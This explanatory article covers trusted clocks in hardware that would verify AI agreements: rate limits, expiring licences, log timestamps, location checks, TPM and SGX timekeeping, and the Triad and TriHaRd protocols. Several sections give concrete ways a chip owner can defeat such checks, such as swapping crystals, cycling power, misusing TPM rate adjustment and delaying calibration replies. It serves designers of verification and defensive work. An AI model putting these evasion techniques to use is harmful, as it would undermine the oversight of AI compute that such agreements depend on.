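# Trusted Time in Hardware That Verifies AI Agreements: Rate Limits, Licences, Logs and Location Checks

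## What does verification hardware need a clock for?

Verification hardware for AI agreements is equipment on or beside computer chips that lets one party check how another uses them. The chips are AI accelerators, specialised processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks, and the largest AI models use many thousands of them for months. People who want to limit AI, by national law or by treaty, often propose attaching the limits to chips because chips take up space, draw power and come from a handful of factories, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists on-chip mechanisms among its means of verification, including a remote switch that an executive council could use to disable chips whose compliance it cannot check.

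Little of this equipment exists yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most, such as trusted counters of a chip's computation, are the least mature.

Verification hardware needs a clock because many of the rules it would check depend on time, such as a monthly limit on computation, a licence that expires on a set date, or a requirement to log which job ran when. If the clock is on the chip, it is in a building that belongs to the party under inspection, and that party may gain from a wrong reading.

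### Who distrusts whom

The Prover is the party that owns the chips and must show that it keeps the agreement. The Verifier is the party, or group of parties, that checks this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows both terms from computer security. In that paper, the Prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the Verifier may be a government body or a third party.

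The Prover holds the chips and controls their power supply, their cooling and every cable that reaches them. Most work on chip security assumes instead that the owner is the victim and someone else is the attacker. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that when hardware is used for verification, the users themselves could be the attackers, which makes protection against physical tampering essential.

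How much effort a Prover would put into cheating depends on who it is. A company that evades a domestic rule has to keep the secret among a few trusted employees, though dozens took part when Volkswagen rigged its emissions tests. A state can assign hundreds of specialists to the job, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes well-resourced states as its main adversary. If the Prover minds getting caught, hardware that shows traces of tampering may be enough, provided that somebody inspects it. A government that has decided to break a treaty openly will not care about traces, so a limit on future use holds against it only if the chip stops working before anyone can remove the limit.

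The Prover also has reason to fear that a device supplied for verification will steal its models or sabotage its data centre, perhaps at a signal or on a timer. Both sides may distrust the manufacturer, and each will be wary of chips made in the other's factories. A state that expects to face checks may even help design the hardware, and could then add a weakness that only its own engineers know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one simple, public design, watch its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample of them apart, though they expect this to be challenging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust.

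### The verification module and what it must trust

A verification module is a small trusted device on or beside an AI chip that measures, limits or reports what the chip does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for the British research funder ARIA, proposes one such module in detail, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that collects data about the chip's work, checks it against the agreed rules and issues a certificate of the result. It can do this on the spot, so the Prover does not have to show its models or code to anyone. The secure enclosure is a casing that protects the processor and the chip from tampering. A simple enclosure only shows that someone has opened it, while a more ambitious one detects the intrusion and destroys the chip, for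 instance by discharging a capacitor into it.

How much the processor can observe and do depends on where it sits. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the module, which can therefore block traffic as well as observe it. They think the network card, which connects a chip to the rest of its cluster, is the most promising part for outsiders to adapt.

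Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals for the whole system. The third is accurate timekeeping, so that the system can support guarantees that depend on time. They therefore want the guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock, which gives the date and time of day, not just the seconds since power-on. They give this requirement a single line. Their later specification for the open-source processor that a development programme should build includes a secure random number generator, protection against voltage attacks and enough memory for months of logs, but not a clock.

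Messages between the module and the Verifier have to pass through the Prover's network in both directions, so the system uses cryptographic tools, including hashes and digital signatures, to detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. A module can therefore store a 32-byte hash instead of a full copy of the chip's memory, and an inspector can later use the hash to check the copy that the Prover hands over. A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a Prover extracts a module's private key, it can sign any message in the module's name.

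The third tool prevents the reuse of old messages. A signature stays valid over time, so a Prover could record an honest report in January and present it again in June. The Verifier therefore sends a nonce, a number used only once, which the module must include in its signed reply. A recording from January cannot contain a number that the Verifier picked at random in June.

A check's trusted computing base is all the parts that must work as intended for the check to be reliable. Designers try to keep it small because auditors have to examine every part, and an attacker needs only one that fails. This is a major reason to use a separate guarantee processor, which can be far simpler than the AI chip it monitors. More complicated hardware has a discouraging record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's features for shielding programs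 and attesting to a machine's state.

Each added function increases what must be trusted, and a clock adds several parts. O'Gara and colleagues sketch a secure clock as a counter that only goes up, at a rate the device keeps correcting for temperature and pressure. This requires sensors and code to interpret their readings. The clock must also run while the chip is off, which requires a battery inside the protected casing. O'Gara and colleagues also note that a small cryptographic module can process its inputs correctly and still give a false result if the inputs are false. The time is one such input, so a module given the wrong date can put a valid signature on a wrongly dated report. Any function that can work without a local clock, meaning an oscillator and counter inside the Prover's own hardware, avoids the need to trust any of this.

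### Four functions that involve time

Compute-rate limits restrict how much arithmetic a chip or cluster may do in a given period. US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ total operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A module can check a total with a counter alone, but to check how fast a chip is actually working, it must also know how long the counting took.

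A rate limit can also take the form of an enforced wait. Petrie and Aarne consider a system that halts any job at 10²⁶ operations. A Prover could get round the cap by saving the half-finished model and feeding it into a "new" job, so they suggest that the module refuse outside data until some months after an auditor first saw its hash. With a wait of three months, they reckon, a job of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months. (Ten stretches have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months, plus the computing itself.)

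With licence expiry, the Verifier, or another authority that both sides accept, issues a signed licence for a particular chip, and the chip stops or slows down once the licence lapses. One proposal that Ansari describes would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Expiring licences are attractive because the authority can withdraw permission by doing nothing. Petrie and Aarne would measure a licence's life with either a secure real-time clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. They note that with a counter, an operator could secretly leave the chip idle and save up its allowance.

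Log timestamps record when a chip did each piece of work. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which the Verifier adds up the chip-hours that declared jobs would need and checks whether enough chip-hours are left over to hide a forbidden job. Timestamps let an inspector match each log entry to a declared job, and a false timestamp could make computing done in March look as if it was done in February.

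Delay-based location checks estimate where a chip is from how quickly it answers. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that the operator of the machine can add delay but cannot take any away. A slow reply therefore does not show that the chip is far away.

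### Duration, order and date

A clock can supply three things, and the four functions do not all need the same ones. The first is a measure of how long something took, which requires no knowledge of the date. Rate limits and location checks need only this, though the intervals range from milliseconds to months. A count of the chip's cycles is a poor substitute over long periods because it measures use, so a chip that runs for only half of April counts only half of the month's cycles.

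A clock can also show the order of events, but so can plain numbering. In a licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each new licence for a chip carries a higher number than the one before, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last it accepted. The operator cannot go back to an older licence, provided the chip stores the last accepted number when the power is off. But numbering doesn't show how much time passed between licences, which could be a minute or a year.

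The date is the hardest of the three to get from inside a chip. A counter can show that 40 days have passed since it was started, but it cannot show that today is 5 March unless an outside source has supplied the date at some point. A licence that is "valid until 31 March" therefore needs the date, while one that is "valid for 30 days" needs a duration. Log entries need dates whenever an inspector wants to compare them with events outside the chip, such as a declared training run or the day a treaty came into force.

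Evidence about when something happened often sets only an earliest or a latest possible time. Suppose a photograph shows a man holding Tuesday's newspaper. The photograph cannot be from before Tuesday, because the paper did not exist yet, but it may well be from a month later. The newspaper therefore gives only a lower bound on the time. If Thursday's edition prints the photograph, that gives an upper bound, because the picture must have existed by then. Together, the two newspapers place the photograph between Tuesday and Thursday.

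The landmark server uses its own clock to find the earliest and latest times at which the chip could have signed its reply. The chip must have signed after the server sent the nonce, because the reply contains it, and before the reply arrived. A chip that has to work out the date for itself can establish less. If it receives a signed message giving the date as 1 March, it can establish only that the date is 1 March or later, because the Prover, which controls the cable, may have held the message back until June.

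A Prover that could tamper with a local clock would sometimes want it to run fast and sometimes slow. If the module relies on that clock, running it fast shortens a three-month waiting period, while running it slow extends a 30-day licence. A safeguard that only prevents the Prover from slowing the clock would protect the licence but not the waiting period.

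## How does a chip keep time, and how can its owner slow, stop or reset the clock?

A digital clock is a counter driven by a steady oscillator. Other parts keep the counter going, or save its value, when the power is off, and a source outside the chip has to supply the date at least once. Each part can fail separately, and an owner who wants a wrong reading can attack any of them.

### From oscillator to date

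The oscillator in most computers is a sliver of quartz in a small metal can on the circuit board. Quartz bends slightly under a voltage and produces a voltage when it bends, so a simple circuit can keep it vibrating at a frequency that depends on its size and shape. Timekeeping crystals usually vibrate 32,768 (2¹⁵) times a second, so a circuit that halves the frequency fifteen times produces exactly one tick a second.

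A chip can also have its own oscillator, built from the same kind of transistors as the rest of the chip. This leaves no oscillator on the board for the owner to replace, but the frequency varies with temperature, supply voltage and small differences in manufacturing. Texas Instruments lists an on-chip oscillator with a typical frequency of 9 MHz that may run at anything from 5.5 to 19.5 MHz before trimming (adjusting each chip individually) and from 8 to 11 MHz afterwards.

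Most logic needs a much faster clock signal than a timekeeping crystal provides, so chips generate one with a frequency multiplier called a phase-locked loop. The loop divides the output of a fast, adjustable oscillator by a fixed number, compares the result with the slow reference signal from the crystal, and adjusts the oscillator until the two match. If the reference runs 1% slow, so does every clock derived from it.

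The counter adds one at every tick. A 64-bit counter of milliseconds would take more than 500 million years to overflow, so an owner cannot wait for it to return to zero. The counter needs power, which in many PCs comes from a coin-sized battery. Other devices have an always-on supply that powers part of the chip while the rest sleeps. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a real-time clock that runs on such a supply in every power mode except the deepest shutdown.

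If the owner unplugs a device that has no battery, the always-on supply goes off too. The device can then only resume from the last reading it saved in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Frequent saving can wear this memory out, so devices may save only at intervals. After a power cut, the clock is behind by the time the device ran after its last save plus the time it spent off.

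A factory, server or administrator can supply the wrong date, and the error then stays in every later reading until someone corrects it.

Manufacturers state an oscillator's accuracy in parts per million (ppm). A clock with an error of 20 ppm gains or loses up to 20 microseconds every second, which can add up to 10.5 minutes a year. SiTime's *Ultra-miniature, Low Power, 32.768kHz MEMS Oscillator*, a datasheet for an oscillator that uses silicon instead of quartz, lists 20 ppm at room temperature and up to 250 ppm across a wider range of temperatures. The oscillator in SiTime's *1.2mm² Micropower, 5 ppm, 32.768 kHz TCXO with In-System Auto-Calibration* measures its own temperature and corrects for it.

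OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, a small security chip that the rest of a machine relies on. All its oscillators are on the chip. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* lists their frequencies as within 3% of target under the intended operating conditions.

| Oscillator | Stated error | Possible error after 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiTime, temperature-compensated | ±5 ppm | 13 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
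| SiTime, uncompensated, room temperature | ±20 ppm | 52 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
| SiTime, uncompensated, widest stated limit | ±250 ppm | 11 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| OpenTitan, on-chip | ±3% | 22 hours | 11 days |

For comparison, the Network Time Protocol, which computers use to set their clocks from servers, allows a drift of 15 ppm, or 1.3 seconds a day, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). With a decent external oscillator, a 30-day licence would end a few minutes early or late at worst. Natural drift is therefore a minor problem for an AI agreement, and tampering is the main one.

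### Four clocks already in use

Many PCs and servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security processor that stores keys and signs reports about the machine's state. Petrie and Aarne name TPM processors among the existing parts that might meet a minimal version of their requirements for the guarantee processor. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an edition of the standard for these devices, defines two measures of time. (The group, an industry body, has since revised the standard several times, most recently in March 2026, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*.)

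The value called Time counts the milliseconds since the timing circuit last received power, and resets to zero when the power fails. Clock advances at the same rate, but the TPM saves it to non-volatile memory at least every 2²² milliseconds (about 70 minutes) and reloads it at the next start. Under the standard, software may set Clock forward and is expected to do so after each start to make up for the time spent off. The only way to set Clock back is to clear the TPM for a new owner. This returns Clock to zero but also makes the old owner's signing keys unusable, so nobody can use them to sign the same early Clock values again.

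After a sudden power cut, the TPM reloads an old clock value, so it may report the same times twice. A flag called "safe" is off while this is possible and turns on again at the next save. The TPM also keeps a reset count, which rises whenever it starts afresh, and a restart count, which rises when it resumes from a suspended state. Its signed statements include both counts, which show that an interruption happened but not how long it lasted. Reading the clock in this verified way takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *TriHaRd* (2025), a proposal for trusted time on rented computers.

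Intel's protected run-time clock is inside its management engine, a separate small processor in many Intel machines. The clock has no starting date. Intel's developer page *Secure Time* explains that each program on that processor must get the date from a trusted source and keeps its own time independently of the others. Intel's *Secure Time Guidelines* advise developers to supply the date only once, during installation or over a secure connection to a server, and to store the resulting settings securely on disk. The program then works out the date from those settings and the running count. Intel warns that in machines without a coin battery, the clock may lose power more than ten times in a product's normal life, so it cannot keep time persistently.

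Intel also used to offer this clock to programs protected by SGX, its trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *SvTPM* (2019) reports that a program received the number of seconds since a reference point and a second number that stayed the same only while the clock was trustworthy. If the second number changed, the program could no longer measure how much time had passed. Intel deprecated the service in 2020, according to Bettinger and colleagues.

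Graphics processors (GPUs), the most common AI accelerators, also have timers, but mainly for measuring performance. NVIDIA's manual for PTX, the low-level language of its GPUs, lists a counter of processor cycles and a 64-bit nanosecond timer. The cycle counter makes a poor clock because a GPU keeps changing its speed to stay within its power and temperature limits. The manual says the nanosecond timer is intended for NVIDIA's own tools and may change or disappear in future GPUs.

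One option Petrie and Aarne consider is running verification logic on the small control processors inside the GPU. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each chip, and some of them run a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. Such logic would be hard to bypass, but without a new protected clock it would have to rely on a timer made for profiling.

OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes how the chip checks its clocks against each other. The chip counts the cycles of its faster clocks during each cycle of a slow always-on clock. It registers an error if a count is above a maximum or below a minimum, or if a clock stops. In the worked example, the slow clock runs at 200 kHz, so a 24 MHz clock should complete 120 cycles in each slow cycle. The smallest deviation that the chip can detect is therefore one cycle in 120, or about 0.83%.

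Software sets the timers' limits and can then lock them. It cannot switch off the clocks that drive the timers, and it can substitute an external clock only in states that allow hardware debugging. OpenTitan's *Clock Manager HWIP Technical Specification* explains that the design minimises software controls to reduce the risk of manipulation. To measure long periods, however, OpenTitan has only a 64-bit counter on the always-on clock. The *AON Timer Technical Specification* allows the counter to be used as a kind of real-time clock while the chip sleeps, but does not guarantee its accuracy. The counter also stops if the chip loses its main power supply.

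### How a clock goes wrong in its owner's hands

If the crystal that provides the chip's reference frequency is on the circuit board, the owner can replace it with one of a different frequency or feed in another signal. Every counter that depends on it then changes speed in proportion. An inspector might notice the altered board, but the chip can detect the change only if it has another oscillator that the owner cannot reach. Otherwise its counters all change speed together, and the error shows up only in a comparison with a clock elsewhere.

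Heat and supply voltage have less effect on a good oscillator. The worst temperature error for an external oscillator in the table is 11 minutes a month. On-chip oscillators are more exposed, and OpenTitan's 3% figure holds only within the intended operating conditions. A Prover controls the cooling and the power, so it can deliberately take the chip outside those conditions. Temperature and voltage sensors would detect this if they were running. According to OpenTitan's documentation, its countermeasures are active in every mode except deep sleep, unless stated otherwise. Deep sleep is also when the chip relies on its always-on counter to track time.

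Disturbing a chip's voltage can defeat a security check without changing the clock's speed. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb the voltage at the exact moment when a chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes. The same might happen when a chip compares the current time with a licence's expiry date, in which case the chip would accept an expired licence even though its clock was right. A common defence is to repeat important steps and look for inconsistent results.

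Cutting the power is easier than either of these, since every owner can do it. A clock without a battery does not count the time it spends off. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that an owner can also, in effect, stop the TPM's clock. If the machine is never on long enough to save a new reading, and never shuts down in an orderly way, Clock keeps repeating the same stretch of time and a time-limited key never expires.

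This does leave traces, since the safe flag stays off and the reset count climbs. The standard suggests rules that use those signs, such as allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots. But such a rule is a nuisance on machines that restart often for innocent reasons, and large AI clusters have frequent hardware faults.

Privileged software, which controls the whole machine, can change a clock without anyone touching the hardware. The TPM standard requires only that Clock run within 15% of the true rate, and lets software adjust the rate by up to 15% in either direction to correct the error. An attacker with the owner's password can misuse this adjustment to make Clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow, the worst case given in the standard. Some TPMs that run as firmware do not support rate adjustment, according to a bug report on Launchpad, a site where developers track software faults.

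If a clock runs 32.5% slow, it counts 0.675 days for each real day, so a 30-day licence lasts 30 ÷ 0.675 = 44.4 days. If it runs 32.5% fast, a 90-day waiting period ends after 68 days. The standard's figure of 32.5% is slightly too high for a slow clock, because two errors of 15% multiply to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which stretches 30 days to 41.5. Anyone with the owner's password can also end a waiting period at once by setting Clock far enough into the future.

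A Verifier could detect a slow clock by asking for signed readings 30 days apart, since the second would show that only about 20 days had passed. The owner could try to hide this by setting Clock forward just before the second reading, but Time would not change, so the difference between Clock and Time would have grown since the first reading. Restarting the TPM would reset Time to zero and remove this evidence, but it would also increase the reset count. The Verifier would then know that something had interrupted the clock, but the owner could blame a power failure.

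Programs on the main processor usually rely on its time-stamp counter, which counts at a steady rate while the machine is on. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can add an offset to the value a program reads or scale it up or down. A program that compares two counters may detect a change of speed, but a pause is harder to detect. In *Triad* (2023), Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer point out that an operating system can freeze a protected program for any length of time, and that the program cannot tell afterwards how long it was frozen. Several protocols, including theirs, therefore have protected programs get the time from other machines.

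### Defences and the trust they require

Comparing several oscillators helps detect tampering if the owner cannot shift them all together. It works best with oscillators that respond differently to heat and voltage, such as a crystal and an on-chip circuit. Two on-chip oscillators of the same type may speed up or slow down together, so the ratio of their frequencies will look normal.

A comparison of two clocks also has to tolerate natural variation. OpenTitan can detect a deviation of 0.83%, but if each clock may be off by 3%, their ratio can be off by about 6% without any tampering. Limits wide enough to avoid false alarms would let an owner change the length of a 30-day period by almost two days. The Verifier must also trust the extra oscillator, the comparing circuit, the limits and whatever the firmware does after an alarm.

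Frequency detectors raise an alarm when an oscillator leaves a fixed range. Many are designed to detect a broken crystal, so their range is too wide to catch an owner who slows the clock moderately. Texas Instruments lists a detector with typical limits of 2.4 and 38.4 MHz, which are one quarter and four times the trimmed frequency of the on-chip oscillator. An owner could replace a 16 MHz crystal with one a third slower without triggering the alarm.

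Putting the oscillator inside a tamper-responding enclosure protects it from replacement, but adds the enclosure's sensors, battery and self-destruct mechanism to the parts that must be trusted. A single battery could run both the sensors and the clock. Such enclosures exist for small security processors. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale from IBM and Private Machines have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. No one has publicly broken these four, although someone did break an older IBM device, and it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat. The owner can also still heat or cool the whole box, so the oscillator needs temperature compensation.

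Restricting who can set the clock protects it from the owner's own software. RPX's *Secure clock on computing device*, an entry in a patent database, describes a clock that only an outside time authority can adjust. The user can still change the displayed time, because the machine stores that change as a separate offset. The owner's password therefore can't be used to change the secure clock, but everyone must also trust the outside authority.

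Counters that cannot go back prevent an owner from resetting the clock, but they use some protected memory. They don't prevent the owner from stopping it, and a designer has to decide what happens after a sudden power cut. Under the TPM standard, the chip moves some stored values ahead to a safe figure at the next start. It does not do this for its Clock value, because every power cut would then push Clock into the future and nobody could set it back.

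The opposite choice would be safer for a licence. If the chip added a full saving interval of 70 minutes to its count after each sudden power cut, nobody could extend a licence by switching the chip on and off. But the same rule would make waiting periods easy to cheat, since fewer than 2,000 power cuts would add 90 days to the count. A verification module that handles both would need two counters, one that rounds up after a power cut and one that rounds down.

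### Timing without steady power or an oscillator

Some physical processes continue while a device is off, and the device can use them afterwards to work out how long it was off. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues, 2012) uses the decay of ordinary static memory, whose cells lose their contents gradually and at different rates when the power goes off. A program fills part of the memory with a known pattern, and when the power returns it counts how many cells have changed. The method measured periods from seconds to several hours, depending on the hardware.

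The method is meant for smart cards and radio tags, which have no battery, so that a card could refuse to answer thousands of guesses in quick succession. Once every cell has decayed, the card can establish only that at least a certain time has passed. Temperature is the main weakness. Cold slows the decay and makes the time without power look shorter, while heat makes it look longer, so an owner can skew the result either way unless the device can account for its temperature while it was off.

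Timers that work by quantum tunnelling can cover much longer periods. In *Self-Powered Timekeeping and Synchronization Using Fowler–Nordheim Tunneling-Based Floating-Gate Integrators* (2017), Zhou and Chakrabartty describe one design that stores electric charge on a conductor completely surrounded by insulating glass, as in a flash memory cell. Electrons tunnel through the glass one by one, and the voltage falls without any outside power.

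The leakage current is roughly proportional to V² × e^(−b/V), where V is the voltage and b is a constant of the device. Solving for the voltage at time t gives V = b / ln(kt + c), where k and c are also constants. The voltage drops quickly at first and then ever more slowly. It is still falling after years, but each additional month is harder to measure. If the logarithm has reached 30, a 0.1% error in reading the voltage produces an error of about 3% in the elapsed time, or roughly a day in a month. That would be accurate enough for a chip to detect that it had been off for weeks, which a TPM cannot do.

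A long calculation can serve as a stopwatch if more machines cannot speed it up. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed one in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). It starts with the number 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The answer is 2^(2^t) mod n. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the squarings cannot be shared out among many chips. Whoever made n by multiplying two secret primes can use them to find the answer quickly, and so can check the result. In *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018), Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues defined calculations that are slow to do but that anyone can check quickly.

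It is better for the verification module to issue a random starting number and for the Prover to do the squaring on its own fastest hardware. The module would gain little by doing the squaring itself, because slowing its clock would also slow the calculation. A correct answer from the Prover proves that at least a certain time has passed. The Prover may take longer, so the method can support a three-month waiting period but cannot make a licence expire.

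The estimated minimum time also depends on a guess about the fastest hardware. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years, allowing for improvements in computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. By then another team, using specially programmed chips, was close to finishing after two months.

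If a designer sets the number of squarings to suit the fastest possible hardware, honest Provers with slower hardware will wait longer than the rule requires. If the best machine needs 50 nanoseconds per squaring and the Prover's needs 200, a wait meant to last three months will take the Prover a year.

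## How well have protected programs kept time on computers run by an attacker?

Cloud customers face a version of the Verifier's problem. They run programs on someone else's computers, and a TEE protects the programs but leaves the clock under the owner's control. Researchers have spent years building and attacking ways for such programs to keep time, and their results are the closest evidence of how well a verification module would keep time.

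Most of this work concerns Intel SGX, which protects a single program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system.

### Why SGX left the clock outside

An SGX program has no more privileges than any other application, so it can reach the network card and most timers only through the operating system. Encryption stops the operating system from changing a message but not from holding it back. In the first generation of SGX, the program could not read the processor's time-stamp counter and had to accept whatever number the operating system gave it. The second generation, SGX2, lets the program read the counter directly, and nobody can alter the counter while the program runs uninterrupted. But the operating system can interrupt the program at any moment, change the counter and then resume the program.

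Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, explain why write-protecting the counter does not solve this. A hypervisor can add an offset to the counter through a separate register. Software must be able to write to that register for it to be useful, so anyone who controls the machine can use it to move the clock forward or back.

Intel's own remedy was its trusted-time service, based on the management engine's clock. Anwar and Srivastava attacked it in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time* without tampering with the clock or breaking the encryption. They made the operating system delay each reply by a random time of up to one second, and the program's measurements of elapsed time were off by several seconds.

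The service has since disappeared from Linux. When a user called SunnySun asked why on Intel's support forum, an Intel employee replied that computer manufacturers had to accept a licence for it, which they could do for factory-installed Windows but not for Linux. Servers never had the service because they lack that version of the management engine. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support page last reviewed in 2021, programs on Linux servers had no way to get trusted time through SGX. Intel recommends remote time sources and the TPM there instead.

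Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) sorted the kinds of time a protected program may have into five levels, and concluded that not every use needs accurate real-world time. *Triad* describes four of the levels:

- T1 provides readings that only ever increase.
- T2 provides a trusted clock elsewhere, but an attacker can intercept, delay and replay its messages.
- T3 provides a local clock, whose readings an attacker can delay only by interrupting the program.
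- T4 provides a trusted clock whose readings nobody can interrupt or delay.

Intel's service fits T2 because programs reached a sound clock over an insecure route. *Aurora* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead reads the machine's timers from a highly privileged firmware mode that the operating system cannot enter. This adds the firmware maker's code to the trusted computing base, and every reading suspends the rest of the machine.

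### Timestamps that run out

*T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) returns to the TPM as a source of time. At installation, the system gets the date from an outside authority and records how it relates to the TPM's clock. It then regularly fetches a signed TPM reading and converts it into a date. On the three machines tested, signed readings took 30 to 402 milliseconds on average, so the system lets the program use each one several times.

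Limiting how many times a program can use each TPM reading also defends against delay. Suppose that a reading takes 80 milliseconds and a busy program needs the time every 2 milliseconds. Hamidy and colleagues divide 80 by 2 to get a limit of 40 uses. If the operating system holds back the next reading for a full second, the program stops after 40 uses, and its customers may notice that the service has slowed.

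But the right limit depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. If demand doubles, an honest machine runs out of uses and stalls. If demand drops to one use a minute, the same limit of 40 lets the program run for 40 minutes on one old timestamp. Hamidy and colleagues concede that the method may not suit programs that seldom need the time, and they had not yet found a way to adjust the limit automatically. Bettinger and colleagues add that someone has to watch for the slowdown. The method is therefore a poor fit for a training run that rarely checks the time and that someone would have to watch for weeks. The TPM's owner can also make its clock run fast or slow, as the previous section described, and no limit on uses would reveal that.

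### A clock shared by three machines

Triad tries to reach level T3 by having several protected programs keep time together. The standard arrangement has three programs, each on its own machine, and a remote time authority that the attacker does not control.

1. Each program measures the speed of its time-stamp counter. It sends the authority a request to reply after a set wait, and counts how far the counter advances in the meantime.
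2. A dedicated thread then reads the counter several times per millisecond, converts the reading into a time and stores it. Other programs that need the time receive the stored value.
3. If the operating system interrupts the thread, the processor sets a flag. The program marks its stored time as tainted and stops giving it out.
4. The program then requests the time from one of the other two. If the answer is later than its own last stored time, it adopts the answer. If the answer is earlier, it keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible step, so that time never runs backwards.
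5. If all three are tainted at once, the program goes back to the authority.

An attacker might also change the counter's speed during an interruption. The program therefore counts how many additions the processor completes in 2 milliseconds and compares this with the counter. If the two differ by more than 5%, the program shuts down and must recalibrate. An operator who slowed the counter by 4% would pass this check and extend a 30-day licence by more than a day. A stricter limit seems possible. When Bettinger and colleagues repeated such a count 10,000 times on a processor core running at a fixed speed, the results typically varied by only 3 instructions in 632,182, excluding two outliers.

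In a 500-second test, Triad's programs took about 300 million timestamps from their own counters and 1,730 from each other, and contacted the authority once. The average error on each machine was under half a millisecond, and the largest error was 28 milliseconds. To get these results, Fernandez and colleagues had to adjust Linux so that it rarely interrupted the programs. It took about 4 seconds for 1,000 interruptions to occur with the normal settings and more than 10 minutes with the adjusted ones. They did not test Triad against an attacker.

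### One bad clock and two honest followers

Triad's code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description and ran three copies, plus a time authority, on one 32-core server. In their version, each program sends the authority some requests for an immediate reply and some for a reply after one second. Network delay affects both kinds equally, so their reply times should differ by exactly one second.

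The operator cannot read these encrypted requests, but it can identify the slow replies because they take more than a second. In the first attack, the operator delayed only the slow replies, by 100 milliseconds. The program then treated 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second's worth. It estimated the counter's speed at 3,191 MHz instead of 2,900 MHz, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. Delaying only the immediate replies made the clock gain 113 milliseconds every second.

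At those rates, a 30-day licence would last 33 days and a 90-day waiting period would end after 81 days. Longer delays would produce larger errors. The check against the processor's additions never raised an alarm, because the counter was running correctly and only the conversion from ticks to seconds was wrong.

A slow clock caused trouble only on the attacked machine, and only when the operator rarely interrupted the program. With frequent interruptions, the program kept correcting its clock from its peers and fell at most about 150 milliseconds behind. When the operator kept other work off that processor core, interruptions came roughly every five minutes, and the clock kept losing time between them. Triad's designers had considered an operator who interrupts the program too often, but not one who rarely does.

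The attacked machine's fast clock spread to the two honest machines. For the first 104 seconds of the test, the honest machines were rarely interrupted and kept good time. Then the experimenters began interrupting them often, and they started requesting the time from the attacked machine. Both clocks jumped forward by about 35 milliseconds and kept jumping after later interruptions. This happened because the rule in step 4 always selects the later time. The service remained just as available, so its users would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

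Even without an attack, the clocks drifted by about 110 ppm, or 9.5 seconds a day, which is seven times what the Network Time Protocol allows. Bettinger and colleagues attribute this to the calibration, which measures speed over about a second. Their set-up may have made Triad look more accurate than it is. All three programs ran on one server, so some interruptions hit them all at once and sent them back to the authority, which reset their errors. This would happen less often on separate machines.

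### Checks that never move the clock

*TriHaRd*, published in December 2025 by a team that includes all three of those researchers, replaces both steps they had attacked. It calibrates by comparing two messages from the authority about 100 seconds apart, so a delay of 100 milliseconds distorts the speed by 0.1% instead of 10%. After that it makes only small corrections. It contacts the authority about every 64 seconds and allows drift of 15 microseconds per second, so the clock passes the check only if it is within 15 × 64 = 960 microseconds of the authority's.

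In TriHaRd, as in Triad, an interruption taints the program's time. TriHaRd also taints its own time after 1.5 seconds without an interruption, so an operator can't avoid the tainting by leaving the program uninterrupted. A processor feature called AEX-Notify lets the program run its own code when it resumes. Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) designed the feature against attackers who step through a protected program one instruction at a time. If the counter has jumped by more than a set amount during an interruption (100 microseconds in the tests), the program records an alarm.

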